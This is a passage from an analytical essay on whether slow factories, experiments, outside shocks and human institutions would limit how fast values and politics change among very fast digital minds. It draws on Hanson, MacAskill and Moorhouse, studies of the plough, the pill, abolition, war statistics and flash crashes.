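MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow research, but they doubt the effect is large enough to prevent a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. One of their arguments is that overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while particle physicists waited for their next accelerator. Economists who believe that weak links limit growth would reply that averages are misleading when fields depend on one another, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that a sector whose productivity rises sharply can end up as a smaller part of the economy.

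Their arguments about the slow fields themselves are more convincing. Researchers with a vast supply of thought could get much more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning a single experiment and analysing its results. High returns would attract money for more laboratories, staffed first by humans and later by robots, and many experiments could run at once.

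Running experiments in parallel doesn't shorten any of them, but it can greatly increase the number of discoveries per year. A technology that needs five two-year experiments in a row takes at least ten years, however fast the researchers think, but a hundred such technologies can be developed at the same time and arrive together. As with elections, the slow step limits their number only if they have to go through it one at a time.

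Amodei thinks that most of the important discoveries in biology do not have to be made one after another, because many are independent. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. His best example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that uses part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about that part since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. The delay came from a missing idea, which faster thinking could have supplied. He concludes that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries ten or more times as often. Over time, he expects such researchers to find ways around more and more of the obstacles, for example by developing tests on cells that replace tests on live animals.

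One participant in a forum discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* thought even this too cautious, and asked how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or circumvented. The question is fair, but nobody can be confident that they can be, either. A trial that measures ten-year survival, for example, takes ten years unless someone finds a reliable early sign of the outcome.

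The model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* can be used to estimate roughly how much these limits slow technological progress. In its simplest version, the speed of progress rises with research effort to the power of 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. A thousandfold increase in effort then makes progress about 180 times faster at first. If physical work and equipment account for 30% of research and don't increase at all, the initial speedup falls to about 38 times. A footnote that credits the economist Philip Trammell considers a harsher case, in which researchers gradually run out of things to do in parallel and must wait for experiments that run one after another. With the footnote's parameters, a thousandfold increase in effort makes progress only about six times faster, and a ten-millionfold increase only 13 times faster.

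Those factors are crude. The first two are probably somewhat low for fast minds, because making researchers faster causes less duplication than hiring more of them. On the other hand, the factors ignore that good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances. Still, they suggest that technology would advance between several times and a few hundred times faster, which is a lot for humans to cope with but well short of a thousand times.

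### Hanson's two clocks

Hanson's emulation scenario combines very fast minds with an economy whose growth depends on how fast factories can produce goods. According to *Variations*, a chapter of his book, the first emulations run at about human speed, but most soon move to a common speed of about 1,000 times human speed, give or take a factor of four. He estimates that the economy doubles about once a month, based on how long factories today take to produce their own mass in goods and on how much growth rates rose from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

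In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson argues that an economy of emulated minds would grow fast mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. In a human economy, a machine may take months to build, but its operator takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Hanson calls it a myth that the growth comes from the speed of the minds, since the money that buys one very fast worker could instead buy a thousand at human speed.

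Instead, the speed of the minds adapts to economic growth. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that emulations would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that what they learned at the start would still be useful at the end. A month at *s* = 1,000 is about 83 lived years, close to the century he mentions. His factor of four gives a range of 21 to 333 lived years.

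The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson's would double every month, so humans would see it grow 180 times faster than today's. But an emulation would experience 83 years between doublings, so the world would change more than five times more slowly per lived year than it does for a human today. An emulation would see growth of about 0.8% per lived year, compared with nearly 5% for humans now.

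The same holds for other forecasts of rapid growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. In their cautious example, automated factories take two years to duplicate themselves and spend three-quarters of their capacity doing so, which gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years. They calculate that a $100,000 robot doing the work of five people could pay for itself in less than six months. They cite fruit flies, which can double their mass in less than a week, as evidence that even faster growth is physically possible.

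| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Speed by the calendar, compared with today | Lived years per doubling at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy today | 15 years | 1 | 15,000 |
| Factories that build factories | 2.5 years | 6 | 2,500 |
| Robots that pay for themselves | 6 months | 30 | 500 |
| Hanson's emulation economy | 1 month | 180 | 83 |
| Growth as fast as fruit flies | 1 week | 780 | 19 |

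Even in the last row, the economy takes longer to double in lived time than it does for people now. At *s* = 1,000, it would have to double every five and a half days for minds to experience growth as fast as people do now.

Hardware also limits how soon minds can reach such speeds. Going from human speed to about a thousand times human speed takes ten doublings of computing capacity, if the number of minds and the efficiency of the chips stay the same. That would take 25 years at one doubling every 2.5 years, or ten months at one doubling a month. Better chips and software would shorten the wait, and a small group could get there at once by taking hardware from everybody else. Rulers and their staff might therefore get the thousandfold speed-up assumed in earlier calculations long before the rest of the population.

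Hanson expects culture to follow a different clock from the economy. The blog post on careers considers an emulation era of ten doublings, which lasts ten calendar months and at least ten subjective centuries. He thinks this leaves "plenty of time for lots of cultural and social change". Culture in his scenario moves with lived time, as proportional scaling would have it, while wealth and technology move with the factories. He asserts the cultural part in passing, so the post is better evidence of what he believes than of what would happen. (He wrote it to show that emulations would have a long era to themselves before other kinds of AI caught up. At past rates of progress, he put human-level AI of the ordinary sort two to four centuries away, a forecast that progress since then has overtaken. The comparison between lived time and economic doublings doesn't depend on it.)

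The number of upheavals depends on whether they follow lived time or economic growth. At one per 200 lived years, the ten months contain about four. If upheavals instead come from economic change, with one for every 13 doublings of the economy (the number in 200 years at today's growth rate), the ten months contain fewer than one. That is still about 180 times the human rate per calendar year, so humans would have reason for concern while the growth lasted.

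Monthly doubling couldn't last very long, however. Hanson's own extrapolation from past eras gives the emulation era a total length of a year or two. Energy suggests a limit of the same order. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, humans now produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much as the planet receives. Growing from the first level to the second would take about 43 doublings, or less than four years at one a month. An economy can become more valuable without using more energy, but it could hardly double in value every month for decades that way. The earlier figure of 250 upheavals in 50 years therefore can't come from monthly doublings, since 50 years would need 600 of them. Most of those upheavals would have to happen after material growth had largely stopped, and whether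 values and politics would keep changing then is a separate question.

### How far apart fast minds can live

Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. People on a video call barely notice that delay, but a mind at *s* = 1,000 would experience it as 67 seconds and a mind at *s* = 1,000,000 as more than 18 hours. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely take the shortest route, so real delays would be longer.

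Hanson calculates in *The Age of Em* that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. At that distance, a signal and its reply take about a tenth of a second of subjective time, which is less than human reaction time. The maximum comfortable distance is inversely proportional to speed.

| Speed-up factor *s* | Lived delay across half the globe, one way | Lived wait for a reply | Distance for easy conversation |
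|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 1,500 km |
| 100 | 7 seconds | 13 seconds | 150 km |
| 1,000 | 67 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 hours | 37 hours | 15 m |

Delays like these would change how people govern, but they would not make a worldwide state impossible. Ministers at *s* = 1,000 could not argue in real time across an ocean, but they could exchange written messages faster than most offices answer e-mail. Britain ran much of India in the age of sail, when a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta. A message sent at the speed of light would seem to take that long only to minds running at about 240 million times human speed.

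People and goods travel more slowly than signals. At *s* = 1,000, a 12-hour flight takes 500 lived days, so a government that had to send soldiers or spare parts to a distant province would face delays much like those of the East India Company. It could send officials as data, but only if someone at the other end was willing to run them. A province that controlled its own machines and electricity could refuse, and would then have about 500 lived days to prepare for whatever the government sent by air.

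Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few large city-states, because people who want to talk to each other have to run close together. He thinks big cities would mean fewer small wars and more big ones. Distance might also make cultures diverge, since residents of one city could talk easily with each other but only correspond with everyone else. However, the *Variations* chapter suggests that typical speeds may slowly fall during the emulation era, as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. Some fast minds would give up part of their speed to stay in touch.

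At a million times human speed, central control becomes much harder. A coup that took one lived day would be over in less than a tenth of a second of clock time, before the city where it happened could get a reply from the other side of the world. A government would have to give local commanders wide powers in advance, as rulers did before the telegraph, and accept the risk that the commanders would use those powers against it.

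Signal delay would barely slow change as humans experience it, though. If passing a law took a thousand rounds of consultation between opposite sides of the Earth, signal delay would add a little over two minutes of calendar time.

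## How far values depend on material conditions

Slow factories and experiments hold back politics and values only if politics and values depend on them. People who appeal to physical bottlenecks usually leave this assumption unstated, and it is stronger than it looks. Plenty of evidence shows that new technology changes what people value. But fast minds might also change their values for other reasons, and when each cause is sufficient on its own, the effects add up. Slow physical change would therefore hold values back only if values stayed roughly the same for as long as material conditions did.

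### Values that follow the economy

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris makes the boldest case for dependence, arguing that a society's values largely follow from how it captures energy. Foragers own little and move often, and they mostly resent anyone who tries to rule them. Farming supports far more people but needs organised labour, and most farming peoples came to accept kings, masters and the authority of husbands as natural. Fossil-fuel economies do best with mobile, educated workers, and people in them have turned against inherited rank and male authority. Morris attributes this pattern to competition, in which societies whose values suit their source of energy tend to outgrow or conquer the rest.

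Even if Morris is right, his theory is too coarse to explain much about upheavals. Farming societies produced Buddhism, Christianity and Islam without changing their source of energy. The Catholics and Protestants who fought each other in the Thirty Years' War both lived in farming societies. A society of fast minds could stay within one of Morris's broad types for thousands of subjective years and fight over religion throughout.

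Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel study a shorter timescale in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). They use surveys from some eighty societies to argue that people who grow up amid scarcity put security and conformity first, while people who grow up secure care more about autonomy and self-expression. Hanson's emulations would have little reason to shift toward autonomy and self-expression. Their economy grows by less than 1% per lived year, and he expects their wages to stay near subsistence, which is partly why he predicts that their values will resemble farmers' values more than ours.

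But prosperity does not fully determine values in these surveys. Countries with Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian pasts hold different values even at similar incomes. Rich societies also have more schools, newspapers and universities, so a correlation between wealth and values could partly reflect the spread of arguments. Two studies of women's work provide better evidence of cause and effect by looking at a single technology.

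### The plough

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Using a plough takes a lot of upper-body strength, and working with draught animals is hard to combine with minding children. Men therefore tended to work the fields in ploughing societies while women worked at home, whereas women did more of the farming in societies that used hoes. Boserup thought that ploughing societies came to see their division of labour as natural and kept that belief after they stopped farming.

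The Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 pre-industrial ethnic groups, records which of them used the plough. Alesina and colleagues matched these groups to 7,612 present-day languages and to a population map to estimate the share of each country's people descended from plough users. They then compared women's labour force participation across countries, adjusting for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies. They also made comparisons within countries and among the daughters of immigrants to the United States.

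| Comparison | Women's labour force participation with full plough ancestry, compared with none |
|---|---|
| 165 countries, in 2000 | 12.4 percentage points lower |
| Women of different ethnic groups in the same district, eight countries | 4 points lower |
| Daughters of immigrants to the United States, by father's country | 4.4 points lower |
| Married daughters of immigrants, both parents from the same country | 13.6 points lower |

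The first difference is large relative to the average across countries, which was 51%. Plough ancestry was also associated with fewer women owning firms and sitting in parliament. The immigrants' daughters are the best evidence that the effect works through beliefs. They grew up under American laws and in American labour markets, so the differences between them probably came from their families. However, they are not a random sample of people from their parents' countries, and some may live in neighbourhoods where the old norms persist.

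Societies that already kept women at home might have been more willing to adopt the plough. To check this, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops ancestral land could support, since wheat, barley and rye reward ploughing much more than sorghum and millet do. When they used only the variation in plough use that crop suitability predicts, the difference between countries grew to 21.6 points. I would not rely much on this figure.

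Female labour force participation today is about 19 percentage points higher where land is suited to sorghum and millet, but having such land does not reliably predict whether people's ancestors ploughed. Crops therefore probably also affect women's work in some way that doesn't involve the plough.

The study also lacks dates for when most groups adopted the plough, so it gives no estimate of how long the norms took to form. Plough ancestry accounts for only 6% of the variation between countries in women's labour force participation. Among American women aged 35 to 44, participation rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970, while the ancestry of the population changed little. That rise is nearly twice the difference that the plough makes.

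For fast minds, how long these beliefs lasted matters as much as where they came from. A tool shaped beliefs that families still held after they had left the land. That is good evidence that values can have material causes, but it also means that present values partly reflect conditions that have disappeared. If values can stay the same while the economy changes, the pace of economic change is a poor guide to how fast values change, and it is less obvious that a stable economy would keep values stable.

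### The pill

The contraceptive pill seems to have changed women's careers and marriages within a decade. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1960, and married women took it up quickly. Most young single women could not get it until the late 1960s, partly because many states treated women under 21 as minors who needed a parent's consent. Around 1970, female college graduates began entering professional programmes in much larger numbers and marrying later. Women made up about 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980.

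Goldin and Katz (2002) argue in *The Power of the Pill* that the pill helped cause both changes. A woman who could reliably avoid pregnancy could begin a long training without giving up sex, and postponing marriage had fewer drawbacks for her. To separate the pill's effect from other changes around 1970, they compared states that gave young single women access earlier with states that did so later, and women born in different years.

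Early legal access to the pill lowered the share of college graduates who married before age 23 by about two percentage points. That share fell from almost half among women born in 1950 to under 30% among those born in 1957, so the legal difference explains only a small part of the fall. The two-point estimate probably understates the pill's own effect, because some women obtained it despite the law and others lived near a state with looser rules. The evidence on careers is less direct. In the working-paper version, Goldin and Katz used the differences between states to examine marriage, but for careers they relied on "striking coincidences in the timing" of changes in careers, marriage, laws and pill use.

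Later work has made the result less certain. Caitlin Myers re-examined the state laws in *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017) and concluded that access to abortion, much more than access to the pill, allowed women to delay marriage and motherhood. States that liberalised early may also have differed in other ways that affected young women. Moreover, age at marriage and enrolment in law school are behaviours, not values. A woman could have already wanted a legal career and pursued it once it became practical.

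A technology can be necessary for a social change without determining when the change happens. Researchers had developed and tested the contraceptive pill by 1960, but for most of the following decade the law kept it from many of the women whose lives it would change most. Faster thinking would have done little to shorten the trials, but it could have greatly shortened the argument over who was allowed to use the pill.

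### Abolition

The British campaign against slavery is the best-known case of people changing moral views by arguing and organising. In 1787 a dozen men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. Five years later nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 voted to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending.

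Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the Caribbean plantations were in decline and that British industrialists no longer wanted to pay to protect them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade and the plantations were both doing well when Parliament acted, and that abolition seriously damaged a profitable business. I find Drescher more persuasive on this point. Industrial Britain had no general economic reason to oppose slavery, since its cotton mills kept buying from American slave plantations until the 1860s.

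A looser economic explanation avoids this objection. Commerce and early industry made wage labour look normal and gave the campaigners newspapers, good roads and a middle class with money to donate. If so, economic development made abolition possible without making it profitable or inevitable.

Many Britons had disapproved of slavery for decades and done nothing about it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the American Revolution gave them a reason to act. The war had damaged Britain's reputation as a defender of liberty, and opposing the slave trade was a way to win back moral standing. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, the British campaign against the slave trade might have started much later and faced a larger bloc of slave owners. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) draws on this work to argue that abolition was far from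 inevitable and that slavery could have survived in an industrial world.

If Brown is right, neither technology nor thinking determined when abolition came. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote down a clear case against slavery in 1688, ninety-nine years before the London committee first met. Minds running a thousand times faster would experience ninety-nine years in about five weeks, but they might then wait a very long time, subjectively, for something like the American war.

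Once the campaign existed, much of its work was gathering testimony, writing pamphlets and collecting signatures, which fast minds could do quickly. Other parts had little to do with persuasion. War with revolutionary France made reformers look disloyal and delayed the ban. A revolt by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last. The navy then spent decades chasing slave ships. With fast minds, British opinion could have changed far ahead of events in the physical world, but freeing people across an ocean would still have depended on those events.

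### Technology and competition over the long run

Abolition may be unusual. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, thinks that technological and economic change has shaped history much more than independent changes in values have. His main example is the Neolithic Revolution, the shift from foraging to farming. Nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, that states should grow or that slavery should become common. People did become less egalitarian and more accepting of slavery, but these changes were largely a result of the new way of life and not the reason people took up farming.

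His explanation resembles Morris's. The available technology favours some kinds of society over others, and the favoured kinds eventually spread. As long as competition is strong, or values drift at random, no generation really chooses what comes next.

Someone replying to Garfinkel noted that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two have similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can matter and last, and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for over a thousand years. He still thinks that technology matters more over longer periods. The average society of 1000 AD was very different from that of 10,000 BC, and he guesses that the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change.

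This is a guess about a history that no one can observe, as he would probably accept. It is also less reassuring than it first seems, because "less than half" still allows for a lot of change, and the period covers 11,000 years, which minds at *s* = 1,000 would live through in 11 calendar years. If a third of the difference between a band of foragers and a medieval kingdom could have arisen without any new technology, people living alongside fast minds might see a change of that size within a decade or so.

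Fast minds would also shift the balance between the two causes towards drift. Technology would advance more slowly per lived year than it does for humans, so values would have more time to drift between inventions. Garfinkel expects random drift to become relatively more important if competition weakens. He does not expect human values to drift arbitrarily far, though, because human biology favours some values over others. Emulations would inherit those biases, but other kinds of AI might not.

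### A model in which values chase their environment

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026) uses a mathematical model to show what follows if values depend on outside conditions. In the model, each human user has a personal AI assistant. The user's values are a point *V* in a space with many dimensions, and the assistant's running estimate of them is another point, *M*. A third point, the environment *E*, represents the values that would serve the user best under current conditions.

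Users learn from experience and move towards *E* at a rate *w*. They also move towards *M* at a rate *α*, because an assistant that has learned a person's old values keeps reflecting them back. The assistant updates its estimate of the person's values at a rate *λ*. Users also influence their neighbours and change a little at random.

In the basic version the environment moves on its own. An extension lets the population influence it as well:

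d*E*/d*t* = *v* + *κ*(*V̄* − *E*).

Here *v* is outside drift, from technological or ecological change for example, and *V̄* is the population's average values. The coefficient *κ* measures institutional responsiveness, or how fast institutions adapt to what people now value. In the long run, values and environment move together at a speed of

*v* / (1 + (*κ*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*)).

If institutions don't respond to people's values at all, *κ* is zero and the environment moves at speed *v*, however far those values lag behind it. More responsive institutions slow the whole society down, because they follow people whose values are always somewhat behind the environment. With Tomašev and colleagues' default settings (*α* and *λ* at 0.1, *w* at 0.05) and an illustrative *κ* of 0.05, society changes at a third of *v*. Without the pull of the assistants, it would change at half of *v*.

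The model describes humans with assistants in a fixed population, with no births or deaths. It does not include fast digital minds, but we can work out what its equations imply for them. Suppose that users and assistants run a thousand times faster while *v* and *κ* stay the same in calendar time. Values then track the environment a thousand times more closely, but they still cannot outrun it. With unresponsive institutions, the long-run speed of value change does not rise. With *κ* at 0.05, it rises from a third of *v* to almost *v*, so a thousandfold speed-up in thinking makes values change about three times faster.

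This is the bottleneck argument in its simplest form, and it works because the model assumes the premise in dispute, that only *v* pushes values steadily in one direction. The result is therefore no evidence that real values behave this way. Random changes, which the formula leaves out, could make values and responsive institutions drift together. But the typical distance of a random walk grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so even if institutions sped up along with the minds, a thousandfold speed-up would multiply that distance by about 32. For the distance to grow in proportion to the speed-up, something would have to keep pushing values in the same direction in lived time, such as a movement that recruits, argues and builds on its earlier successes.

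Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes values should follow the environment. Real conditions can change for the worse, for instance by eroding human rights protections, and an assistant that holds people to their older values might then be a safeguard.

### Values that need no new technology

Many of the material causes of human values, such as farm work, pregnancy and dependence on harvests, would not apply to digital minds. Digital minds would still depend on the price of hardware and electricity, the cost of making a copy, and who controls the machines. Their attitudes to work, saving and copying themselves would probably follow these conditions fairly closely, and so would change at the pace of manufacturing and engineering.

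Religious and ideological divisions look much less constrained by material conditions, since people living in the same conditions have often split over doctrine. The same goes for beliefs that rest on bad factual arguments, such as the old case for keeping women out of the professions, and for views about who deserves moral concern. The Germantown Quakers, for example, concluded that slavery was wrong without the help of any new invention. Such changes mainly require conversation and organisation, so among fast minds they could happen much faster than physical changes. Some would still have to wait for an event that prompts people to campaign for what many of them already believe.

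Whether humans are owed income and property they no longer earn is one of these less constrained questions. Digital minds could change their answer without any new technology. Competition might also reduce support for humans, though more slowly, if societies that ended it could afford more hardware and outgrew those that didn't.

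## External shocks and human schedules

British opponents of slavery held their views for decades before the American Revolution gave them a reason to act. If political change usually requires events like that, its pace depends on how often they happen, and faster thinking might not make them happen any sooner. Human institutions could slow change further, because an election or a court case takes weeks or months even when the people who want a result made up their minds long ago.

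### Critical junctures

Political scientists often describe an institution's history as long stretches of stability broken by critical junctures, short periods when much more can change. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely to affect an outcome than before or afterwards. Economic, cultural and organisational pressures normally leave politicians few options. During a juncture those pressures weaken, and a handful of powerful people can set a course that becomes harder to reverse with each later step.

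The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 led to such a period. It gave the minister who took charge of the rescue and rebuilding, later the Marquis of Pombal, almost complete control of the Portuguese government. Within four years he had used that power to break some of the leading noble families and expel the Jesuits, though the earthquake had made neither step necessary.

A juncture can end without change. Capoccia and Kelemen include near misses, in which people seriously considered an alternative and then restored the old order. Some European democracies between the world wars survived crises this way because their leaders made the right decisions. A juncture for one institution may also leave others untouched, so a country can rebuild its party system while its courts stay the same. For humans living alongside fast minds, a critical juncture would therefore be dangerous but not always harmful.

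Capoccia and Kelemen use "relatively short" to mean short compared with the period that the juncture shapes. A decade can count as a juncture if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the next year. The theory therefore sets no fixed length for a juncture. If everything in a society ran a thousand times faster, the junctures and the stable periods would shrink together, as proportional scaling assumes. Whether that would happen depends on what causes the junctures.

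Some shocks come from outside a society, such as earthquakes, solar storms, new diseases and natural changes in climate. A society produces others itself, including financial crashes, coups and wars. Only the outside shocks occur at the same calendar rate however fast minds run. If they opened a juncture every 50 calendar years, a society running at *s* = 1,000 would experience 50,000 lived years between junctures.

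Some shocks are only partly external. A pandemic may begin with a wild animal and then spread through air travel. Industry is causing current climate change, but oceans and ice sheets respond over decades and centuries. Fast minds might also prevent some outside shocks from becoming political crises. Three days' warning of a hurricane would give them about eight lived years to prepare.

Outside shocks limit the pace of political change only if upheavals can't happen without them. If outside and internal causes each add to the rate of upheaval, as in the additive hazard model, the outside ones set a minimum rate but no maximum. Any speedup then depends on how often a society of fast minds would produce its own shocks.

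### Two centuries of wars

Among self-produced shocks, war has the best long-run statistics. In the middle of the twentieth century, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars between states begin at random and at a constant average rate. Clauset tested this claim with modern methods in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and described the test in more detail in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The data cover 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the longest gap was 18 years.

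Clauset fitted a constant rate to the gaps between wars and compared the real record with simulated ones. If the rate were constant, about 13% of records would fit the model at least as badly as the real one (*p* = 0.13), which is too many to rule out a constant rate.

Over the same period, world population grew from about 1.1 billion to 6.4 billion, so humanity collectively lived nearly six times as many years per calendar year at the end as at the start. The number of wars did not grow in proportion. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) count 38 interstate wars since 1946 in the same database, which leaves 57 for the 123 years before. A constant rate would put about 30 of the 95 wars in the later period, while a rate proportional to population would put about 53 there, based on rough population figures. The actual number is closer to the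 constant-rate estimate, though a modest rise in the rate is possible.

Population growth added minds without making any of them faster, so this is not evidence against scaling with lived time. Proportional scaling counts years along one shared timeline, so it also predicts a steady rate of wars here. The record does suggest that adding minds, for instance by copying them, need not bring proportionally more wars.

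Faster communication is a closer analogue to faster minds. In 1823 a dispatch took weeks to cross the Atlantic, and after 1866 a telegram could do it in minutes. Governments could then exchange threats and offers thousands of times faster, yet wars began only about 1.4 times as often after 1945 as before. This is mild evidence that faster messages do not by themselves speed up war. However, the leaders who read the messages still thought, slept and consulted colleagues at human speed.

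Other changes make even this comparison hard to interpret. The number of states rose from about two dozen to more than 190, and the number of pairs of states that could in principle fight rose from fewer than 300 to about 18,000. Most of those pairs are too far apart to have much to fight over. Many of the new states had been colonies, and the database puts a colony's war against its rulers in a separate category. After 1945, nuclear weapons probably deterred some wars between great powers. Growing restraints on fighting could have roughly offset a growing tendency to fight.

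Clauset suggests a regional version of this, in which peace in Europe offset more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. He also warns against the obvious corrections. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states produces an apparent decline even if nothing has changed, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. Dividing war deaths by world population means assuming that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionally more violent. He calls the steadiness of the record "a profound mystery for which we have no explanation".

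Clauset writes that individuals shape particular wars but that the international system moderates their influence over the long run (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). If so, a few fast advisers in otherwise human governments might not change the frequency of war much. This reasoning would not apply to states made up entirely of fast minds, because the international system would speed up too.

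With only 95 wars, the statistics could also miss a substantial change. Large wars, which Clauset defines as having at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6 years up to 1939 and about every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. A stretch at least that peaceful appears in 62% of the histories that his constant-rate model generates, and the peace would have to last about another century before he could distinguish it from luck. Clauset, Walter and colleagues note that claims of lasting trends remain controversial. Clauset's analysis also leaves out civil wars, which have different causes. There have been 191 civil wars since 1946, five times the number of interstate wars. They may matter more for protective norms because the parties are often fighting over who will make the laws.

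Clauset's model implies a war on the scale of the Second World War about once in 161 years. For minds at *s* = 1,000, that interval stays the same if the hazard follows the calendar, but shrinks to about two calendar months if it follows lived time. We can't tell from the historical record which it follows, because *s* was always 1.

### Markets at machine speed

Some participants in financial markets have become much faster. Computer programs now do most of the trading in American shares, and the fastest react in a tiny fraction of the time a person needs.

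American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash". According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the main trigger was a mutual fund's program that sold 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, in about 20 minutes. Prices were already falling that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) puts the steepest part of the fall at more than 600 points on the Dow Jones index in about five minutes. The shock arose inside the market rather than from an outside event such as an earthquake or a declaration of war.

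During the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic safeguard on the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in a futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then began to recover. Regulators took longer to respond. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (SEC, 2010). In June the SEC approved a rule to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). In May 2012 it approved a replacement system, which temporarily stops trading in a share when its price swings too fast and was then due to start the following February (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*, 2012).

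| Response | Time after the crash | Multiple of the five-minute fall |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary findings | 12 days | 3,500 |
| Approval of the first halts for single shares | 5 weeks | 10,000 |
| Final report | 21 weeks | 42,000 |
| Approval of the replacement system | 2 years 1 month | 220,000 |
| Planned start of the replacement system | 2 years 9 months | 290,000 |

Much smaller and faster crashes are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 share price moves from 2006 to 2011 that exceeded 0.8%, took less than 1.5 seconds and included at least ten consecutive steps in the same direction. That is roughly a dozen per trading day. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds, too short for any human to intervene. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate.

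Events that lasted more than a second had the same distribution of sizes as price movements over longer periods, but shorter ones did not. The pattern changed at about the limit of human reaction time. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), argues that the speed-up created a new kind of behaviour instead of a faster version of the old one. Its proposed explanation is that only simple programs can act within milliseconds. Few simple strategies are available, so many programs follow the same one, and the price jumps when they all act together.

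If this is right, the number of upheavals could rise more than proportionally with speed. But fast digital minds might avoid this problem. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 would experience a 25-millisecond crash as 25 seconds, which is long enough to consider whether everyone else was making the same mistake. The comparison with such crashes would fit better if the emulations were copies of one another and tended to reach the same answer even after thinking.

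Crowding among machines may also not be the main cause. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) looked for the same kind of event in 100 heavily traded American shares. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although a third of the 2021 events fell on a single day in January, when investors who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began. Henrichs and colleagues infer that many of these events happen when traders cancel offers and so few remain that one order can move the price a long way. Humans can also cancel offers and place large orders, so on this account machines explain why these price moves take only milliseconds, but they don't necessarily cause them.

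In both accounts, the shock arises inside the market and ends before people can respond. But thousands of small crashes before May 2010 did not lead regulators to require trading halts for individual shares. They required them only after that month's flash crash, which nobody could overlook, and took about two more years to approve the system that replaced those first halts. The flash crash was arguably a critical juncture for trading rules, but it left American government otherwise unchanged. Institutions still changed at human speed even though the shocks came at machine speed, because humans wrote the rules.

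### Waiting for people

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while human thought and institutional timetables do not. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they imagine the events of the past century happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

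Their comparison with people who are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day describes the same tenfold mismatch from the human side, since that is a tenth of a normal waking day. Against minds running a thousand times faster, the equivalent would be about one minute a day, which is enough time for a legislator to vote but hardly enough to read the bill.

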